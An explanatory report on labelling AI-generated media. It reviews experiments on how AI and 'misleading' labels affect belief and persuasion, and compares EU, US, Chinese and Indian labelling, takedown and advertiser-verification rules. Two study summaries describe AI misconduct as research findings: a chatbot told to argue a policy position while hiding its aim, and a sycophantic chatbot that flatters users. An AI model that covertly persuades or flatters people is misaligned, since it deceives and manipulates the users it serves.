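The label "made with AI" describes how a video was made, while "false" or "misleading" is a judgement about what it claims. An AI avatar video that gives accurate vaccine advice should carry only the AI label, whereas the slowed-down recording that made Arvind Kejriwal sound drunk should be labelled misleading but not AI-made, since nobody needed AI to make it.

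*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that fact-checkers or journalists had found misleading. The post had either no label or one of several small banners below the image. After an unrelated task, people rated how much they believed the post's claim.

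In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "false" by 0.23 and "manipulated" by 0.27. Only the difference between "AI-generated" and "manipulated" was statistically reliable. "AI-generated" had no reliable effect on whether people said they would share or like the post, while the other labels reduced both. In the second experiment, a label calling the image both AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

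People therefore seem to treat "AI-generated" as a hint that a claim is false, but not as a reason to stop sharing it, perhaps because a picture of a politician can be funny even if AI made it. The experiments used only misleading still images, so they don't measure how much the labels would reduce belief in something true.

In political advertising, a label's wording and context also affect whom viewers blame. Scott Brennen's team at New York University tested two disclaimers, according to Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). One said that the video showed speech or conduct that did not occur, and the other said only that the video was made with generative AI. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* reports that labels on attack ads tended to turn viewers against the candidate who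 paid for the ad rather than the one it attacked. A label can therefore hurt the candidate behind an attack even if viewers still partly believe it.

### Labels on arguments

Learning that a video confession is fake removes its value as evidence, but an argument can be sound no matter who makes it. For example, if imported medicines are cheaper, that is a reason to import them even if an AI model generated the argument.

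In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI labels make text less persuasive. In 2024 they gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, the messages moved support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

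Among people who saw an author label, 92% believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were. The estimated difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The study would have clearly detected a label that halved the messages' effect. However, the word "expert" may have offset some distrust of AI, the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, and they had chosen policies on which few people hold firm views. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) similarly reports that AI labels made people think a text was less accurate and lowered their interest in the policy it described, but did not significantly change their support for the policy.

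*AI Awareness and Tobacco Policy Messaging Among US Adults* (Alber, Askay and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test with persuasive video. In early 2024, 500 people watched a video in which a synthetic voice told a story of addiction to flavoured vapes, followed by a call to end sales of flavoured tobacco. Afterwards the researchers told some viewers that the narrator was AI, some that it was human, and some that nobody knew which it was. They told the rest nothing.

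| What viewers learned about the narrator | Rating of the speaker (1–5) | Perceived effectiveness (1–5) | Credibility (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was AI | 3.25 | 3.51 | 4.03 |
| It was human | 3.65 | 3.75 | 4.20 |
| Nothing | 3.60 | 3.79 | 4.19 |

Viewers who were told the narrator was AI rated it significantly lower, but none of their other ratings, including those of the message, differed significantly. The study could have missed a modest effect. With roughly 120 people per group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations, and the gap in perceived effectiveness between viewers told "AI" and those told nothing was about 0.28. The video showed only words on a plain background, so the result may not apply to a lifelike avatar. The study measured how convincing the video seemed, but not whether anyone's view of the policy changed.

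*From AI labels to trust*, an experiment with AI-generated videos, similarly found that labels made the videos seem less authentic but did not directly change viewers' trust in them or intention to share them.

### Telling people what the persuader wants

A label might reduce persuasion more if it revealed the persuader's aim. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for one side. Their attitudes moved by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. A third group saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. That group's attitudes moved by 6.3 points.

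The plain label added little, since 98% to 99% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. But the instructions were new to them. This fits the Persuasion Knowledge Model, in which people cope with persuasion by recognising the persuader's goals. However, people read about the position, the method and the secrecy all at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

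Warning people about a chatbot's fault doesn't always protect them from it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels with 2,610 participants on a chatbot that flatters its users. A label warning about the flattery slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

None of these experiments tested a video with a notice such as "A campaign made this video to lower your opinion of the candidate". Such a notice might have less effect on viewers of an attack advertisement than it had in the chatbot experiment, because they usually know what the advertisement is for. Viewers would learn more from the notice if the video looked like a news report or a leaked confession.

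### What viewers infer from a missing label

If some AI videos are labelled, viewers may conclude that unlabelled videos are real, or even that their claims are true. Researchers call the second inference the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), earlier research on warnings found that this effect persists even after people learn how the labelling policy works.

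In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested how AI labels affect people's judgments of whether claims are true. They showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each post paired a true or false claim with an AI-generated image or a real photograph. One group saw no labels, one saw labels on every AI image, and one saw some labels in the wrong places.

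Labels slightly raised the share of false claims with AI images that people correctly rejected, from 82.1% to 84.9%. But people in the groups with labels were also more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have judged claims by whether the image had a label, treating labeled ones as false and unlabeled ones as true.

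The side effects matter more when platforms miss many fakes. Suppose platforms label a share *c* of fakes. Labels reduce belief in each labelled fake by *r* points on average, and increase belief in each unlabelled one by *i* points. Total belief in fakes falls only if

*c* × *r* > (1 − *c*) × *i*.

If platforms label a third of fakes, labelling does more harm than good once it raises belief in each unlabelled fake by more than half as much as it lowers belief in each labelled one. For example, a 5-point rise for each unlabelled fake would cancel out a 10-point drop for each labelled one. This calculation leaves out old footage with false captions, which no AI label would cover.

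The size of this effect for video is unknown. Höltervennhoff and colleagues used still images, and they note that an earlier study of AI labels on headlines found no such spillover. Labels could also have the opposite effect and make people trust unlabelled videos less, as general warnings do.

### Reasons to label anyway

Reducing persuasion is not always the right aim. If a health department uses an avatar to give accurate advice, a label that made people ignore the advice would do harm. The label works if viewers learn that they are watching an avatar, even if they find the advice as convincing as before. Viewers may also care about the use of AI for reasons unrelated to truth, such as whether a company paid actors or whether the person on screen agreed to appear. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, 75.7% of participants who had seen the labels wanted them on real platforms.

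Labels can hurt honest advertisers. A study by the political consultants' foundation found that AI disclaimers made voters more mistrustful even of advertisements that contained no AI, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. The consultants have an interest in fewer disclaimers. In contrast, TV Technology's *Study* describes an industry test in which 900 Americans saw video advertisements with four kinds of label. Awareness of AI rose, and no measure of the advertisements' performance fell. Voters probably expect more deception from politicians than from consumer brands, which may explain the difference.

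How much disclosure reduces a video's effect may also depend on the subject. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* reports that such images backfire when people suspect that AI made them. Viewers may wonder why a campaign about real floods used an invented image when real photographs were available.

The case for labeling deceptive videos is stronger, because labels reduce the harm even when they don't eliminate it. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* found substantial evidence, in three experiments with 1,718 people, against the old worry that a correction could spread a false claim by repeating it to people who had never heard it.

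Viewers have to notice a label before it can help them. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning on its own for at least five seconds, but the label on the Republican deepfake of James Talarico was tiny, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). The experiments therefore probably overstate how well such small labels work.

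## What do laws and platforms require?

The European Union (EU), China and India require labels on realistic AI video. The United States has no general federal rule of this kind, though some states do. Judges have struck down several state laws on election deepfakes. Laws against fraud and false advertising also apply in all these places, so a label doesn't make a false claim legal.

### Marking AI output

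The EU's AI Act distinguishes between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally. Its Article 50 requires providers of generators to mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December to comply.

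Minor edits need no mark. Guidelines adopted in July by the European Commission (2026) exempt edits such as colour correction, noise removal and face blurring, but not face replacement or voice cloning. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could pay up to €30 million, and a small company with a turnover of €2 million could pay up to €60,000.

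In June 2026 the EU published a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, on how to comply. According to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), providers that sign the code must mark most content in at least two ways, with digitally signed provenance data and an invisible watermark, because no single technique is good enough yet. They must also offer a detector, normally for free, and forbid users from removing the marks. By 2 February 2027 they must introduce a shared way to detect watermarks.

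By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, according to a list from the European Commission (2026). They include OpenAI, Google, Meta and the avatar company Synthesia, but not ByteDance, Alibaba, Kuaishou or MiniMax, which make several of the leading video generators. Signing doesn't prove that a company complies. Companies that haven't signed must still obey Article 50 if they offer their generators in the EU, and authorities may ask them for more evidence.

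California's AI Transparency Act puts similar duties on providers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. They must add a hidden mark, offer a free detector and let users add a visible label. The state postponed the start date from January to 2 August 2026. Each violation can cost $5,000 a day. From January 2027, large platforms that find provenance data in a file must also tell users about it.

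### Telling viewers

Viewers can't see a hidden mark, so Article 50 also requires deployers to tell them about any "deep fake". The EU's definition covers realistic video of people, objects, places or events that could plausibly exist, so even an invented presenter counts. The deployer doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone, and it can be enough that part of the likely audience, such as children or older people, would mistake the video for a real recording. People who make videos for purely private purposes are exempt.

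In the European Commission's examples, a company that uses a realistic avatar of its chief executive to congratulate staff must label the video, but a cheese manufacturer doesn't need to label an advertisement that shows mice arguing about cheese. A carmaker can also put an AI background behind a real car without a label, provided the advertisement doesn't mislead people about the car.

Viewers must be able to notice the label without special software when they first see the video. The code of practice offers a free icon with the letters "AI", which deployers can place in a top corner. In long or live videos, deployers should repeat it for people who join late.

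Artistic and satirical works must still disclose deepfakes, but their duty is lighter. A film, for example, can disclose them in the end credits. The lighter duty applies only if the audience can easily tell that the work is art, fiction or satire. If a video is both creative and informative, the normal rule applies. The Commission also excludes from the lighter duty an AI influencer that only demonstrates a sponsored product.

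If these rules applied in Texas, Ken Paxton's video of James Talarico rewriting the Bible in crayon would probably count as satire. The Republican committee's deepfake of Talarico reading out his old posts was meant to inform voters about what he had written, so it probably wouldn't count as satire and would need a label that viewers could easily see.

The table compares the EU's rule with three others.

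| Place | Who must act | What triggers the duty | In force since | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Professional users of AI | Realistic video that people could mistake for real | 2 August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| New York | Advertisers who know they are using AI performers | An invented AI performer in an advertisement | 9 June 2026 | $1,000, then $5,000 for each later violation |
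| China | AI services, uploaders and platforms | AI-generated content, realistic or not | 1 September 2025 | Penalties under other internet laws |
| India | AI services and platforms | Realistic synthetic images, audio or video | 20 February 2026 | Loss of legal immunity for users' posts |

China's rules require a visible label at the start of a video and a hidden one in the file's data. Platforms must check for the hidden label and, if they find it, tell viewers that the video is AI-generated. If it is missing but the uploader says the video is AI-made, they must label the video as possibly AI-generated. If they only detect traces of AI, they must label it as suspected. These three levels suit unreliable detectors better than a yes or no. A forger could exploit an exception that lets an AI service supply a video without a visible label if the user requests this and accepts responsibility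 for labelling it. The service must then keep a record for at least six months.

India requires a prominent label on synthetic video and, where technically feasible, permanent data in the file that identifies the tool used to make it. Platforms with more than five million registered users must also ask uploaders whether a video is synthetic and use software to check the answer. Routine editing is exempt. The government dropped an earlier proposal that labels cover at least 10% of the picture.

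### Banning certain uses

Article 5 of the AI Act bans harmful manipulation, whether or not a video has a label. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions, all of which a case must meet:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market or uses one.
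2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or do so in practice, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies. A sentimental soft-drink advertisement would fail at least the last condition. A deepfake of a finance minister that persuades people to hand over their savings could meet all four. It would be harder to show that a political deepfake meets them, because a regulator would have to connect it to decisions that voters would not otherwise have made, and experiments usually find small average effects on votes.

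Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The provider of a general-purpose generator breaks this rule if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images and the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions.

American states have mostly focused on elections. Hawaii's Act 191 made it a crime to distribute "materially deceptive media" without a disclaimer, in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. The satirical website Babylon Bee sued, and in January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park ruled the law unconstitutional, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) describes. Park found that the law discriminated by content and speaker and restricted political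 speech, according to The Washington Times (2026). American courts allow such a law only if it serves a compelling purpose and restricts no more speech than necessary. In August 2025 another federal judge, John Mendez, struck down a California ban on deceptive election content, also on free-speech grounds.

Minnesota can still enforce its 2023 ban on deepfakes meant to influence elections. In February 2026, a federal appeals court refused to suspend the ban during a lawsuit because the challenger, state representative Mary Franson, had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The decision was based on her delay, so it doesn't show that the ban is constitutional.

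No federal rule covers AI in political advertisements generally. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission decided not to write one. It said that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation also applies to AI. That ban mainly concerns campaigns that pretend to speak for an opponent, so it may not cover an AI-generated video that only shows an opponent behaving badly.

### Removing content

The main American removal law is the Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers real and AI-made intimate images. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can penalise platforms that don't. Anyone who knowingly publishes such images can go to prison for up to two years, or three if the victim is a child. The act doesn't cover fakes that aren't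 intimate, such as a video of a politician confessing to bribery or a doctor giving an endorsement.

California's AB 2655 also required large platforms to take down election deepfakes within 72 hours of a user's report, according to Pew Research Center's *Judge strikes down California law restricting AI deepfake content during elections* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that Judge Mendez struck down the law after a challenge by Elon Musk's company X and others. He relied on a federal law that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts, not on the right to free speech. Television stations have less freedom than platforms to remove a deepfake, because federal law forbids them to censor a candidate's own advertisements.

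India sets the shortest deadlines. Platforms must remove unlawful content within three hours of a court or government order, and intimate images within two hours of a complaint. They have little time to check whether a complaint is justified, so they may remove lawful videos to be safe.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to deal promptly with reports of illegal content, but sets no fixed number of hours. Whether content is illegal doesn't depend on whether it has an AI label. The largest platforms must also reduce risks to elections and public debate, for example by clearly marking deceptive videos. Unlike Article 50 of the AI Act, this duty also covers fakes made without AI. Fines under the Digital Services Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

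### Verifying advertisers

A label doesn't tell viewers who paid for a video, or help a victim find the seller. Some laws therefore require companies to check who they are dealing with:

- In the EU, online marketplaces must collect and check sellers' identities. Platforms must also show who placed and paid for an advertisement, but they have no general duty to verify every advertiser.
- In the United States, online marketplaces must verify sellers with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue within a year. A company that advertises on social media but sells through its own website falls outside this rule.
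- In China, companies that publish internet advertisements must check and record the advertiser's real identity, address and contact details.

Political advertising in the EU has stricter rules. Since October 2025, an advertisement must name its sponsor and link to details of the money spent. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU instead of complying. In the United States, both companies require political advertisers to verify their identity. Verification makes it easier to hold a known group responsible but doesn't make its videos more truthful.

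Verification can also fail if a fraudster uses a stolen identity or someone else's account. Ads placed through an agency can get past it too, as in the Reuters test of Meta, so a platform has to check both the agency and its client.

### The rules of YouTube, Meta and TikTok

All three companies have their own rules, which apply even where no law requires a label. Meta announced its approach in February 2024 (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*), and YouTube introduced its disclosure rule the following month.

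| | YouTube | Meta | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users must disclose | Realistic altered or synthetic scenes | Photorealistic video and realistic audio | Realistic AI images, audio and video |
| Political advertisements | Advertisers must disclose realistic synthetic people and events | Advertisers must disclose realistic synthetic people and events | Not accepted |
| Action against undisclosed content | Can add a label, remove the video or stop the creator earning money | Can add a label or reject the advertisement | Can add a label or remove the video |

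The companies differ most in how they treat a deceptive video that has a label. In 2024 Meta stopped removing videos just because they were manipulated with AI, and now removes them only if they break another rule, such as its ban on fraud. TikTok bans some fakes even if they are labelled, including those that imitate a news organisation or falsely show a public figure endorsing something. YouTube lets people ask it to remove a synthetic copy of their face or voice, and considers whether the video is parody when deciding.

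Enforcement has fallen well short of the rules. All three companies left many AI posts unlabelled in Indicator's audits, and TikTok was slow to remove the deepfakes that used a British professor's likeness to sell supplements.

Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, examined a similar failure in 2025. A Facebook video used a poor imitation of the former footballer Ronaldo Nazário's voice to promote an online game. Meta left the video up after users reported it and removed it only after the board took up the case. The board found that ordinary reviewers were not allowed to enforce the rule against fake celebrity endorsements and that Meta was probably allowing a lot of this fraud.

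### One advertisement under three sets of rules

Suppose a small company posts a video advertisement in which a woman in a white coat says she is a rheumatologist and that the company's capsules cure joint pain. The woman is an avatar, no such doctor exists, and the video has no label disclosing that it was made with AI.

In the EU, the company has broken Article 50, because a realistic invented person counts as a deep fake and a sales pitch doesn't qualify for the lighter rule. A label would not make the advertisement legal, because EU food law bans health claims that cite an individual doctor's recommendation, even if the doctor is real, and bans supplement sellers from claiming to cure a disease. If the avatar also told viewers to stop taking their heart medicine, the company might break Article 5 as well, since significant harm would be likely.

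In New York, the missing label could cost the company $1,000 for a first violation. Most other states have no rule about avatars in ordinary advertisements, but the FTC can act against the company in any state because the doctor's recommendation is invented and the company has no good evidence for the cure. In the US, unlike in the EU, a real doctor could recommend a supplement if the claims were accurate and the advertisement disclosed any payment.

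In China, the company must declare that the video is AI-made, and the platform must label it. Advertising law forbids health-food sellers from claiming that their products treat disease. It also bans endorsements of health foods, though it is less clear whether the ban covers an avatar, because the law defines an endorser as a person or an organisation.

In all three places, the false cure and the invented doctor are more serious problems for the seller than the missing label. But if the seller is anonymous and based abroad, regulators may be unable to fine them. The platform is then the only company regulators can reach that can stop the advertisement.

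### Objections to the rules

Satirists object that a disclaimer can ruin a joke and that fear of prosecution will deter lawful jokes too. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, calls Hawaii's law overly broad and the ruling against it an important victory for satire. Critics of Minnesota's ban complain that it doesn't exempt parody, according to *Just the News* (2026), a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, whose lawyers are challenging the ban.

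Supporters of such laws reply that a candidate can't wait years for a defamation verdict when a fake confession appears two days before the vote, and that a disclaimer leaves the video online. Both points are reasonable, but Hawaii's law failed in court even though it allowed such videos with a disclaimer. A law limited to realistic fakes that the publisher knows are false, with an exemption for satire, would restrict less speech and might have a better chance in court. States have more freedom to regulate product advertisements, because the US Constitution doesn't protect misleading commercial speech.

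Technology companies object to the cost and the number of labels. Meta warned that a growing variety of labels could end up "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3 turnover fines in 5 days* (2026). Google also complained of regulatory complexity. The EU's common icon and its exemptions for minor edits partly address these objections. The audits suggest that missing labels have so far been a bigger problem than excessive ones.

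A video may pass through a model developer, an editing tool and an advertising agency before anyone sees it. DLA Piper warns that each company may assume another is responsible for the label. The companies can assign that responsibility in their contracts, but each remains liable for its own duties under the AI Act.

Labelling rules can be useful even though criminals will ignore them, because a missing label is much easier to prove than a false medical claim, which may require expert evidence. A regulator could therefore act quickly against a seller it can identify. Against sellers it can't identify, checks on advertisers and quick removal are likely to achieve more than another label.
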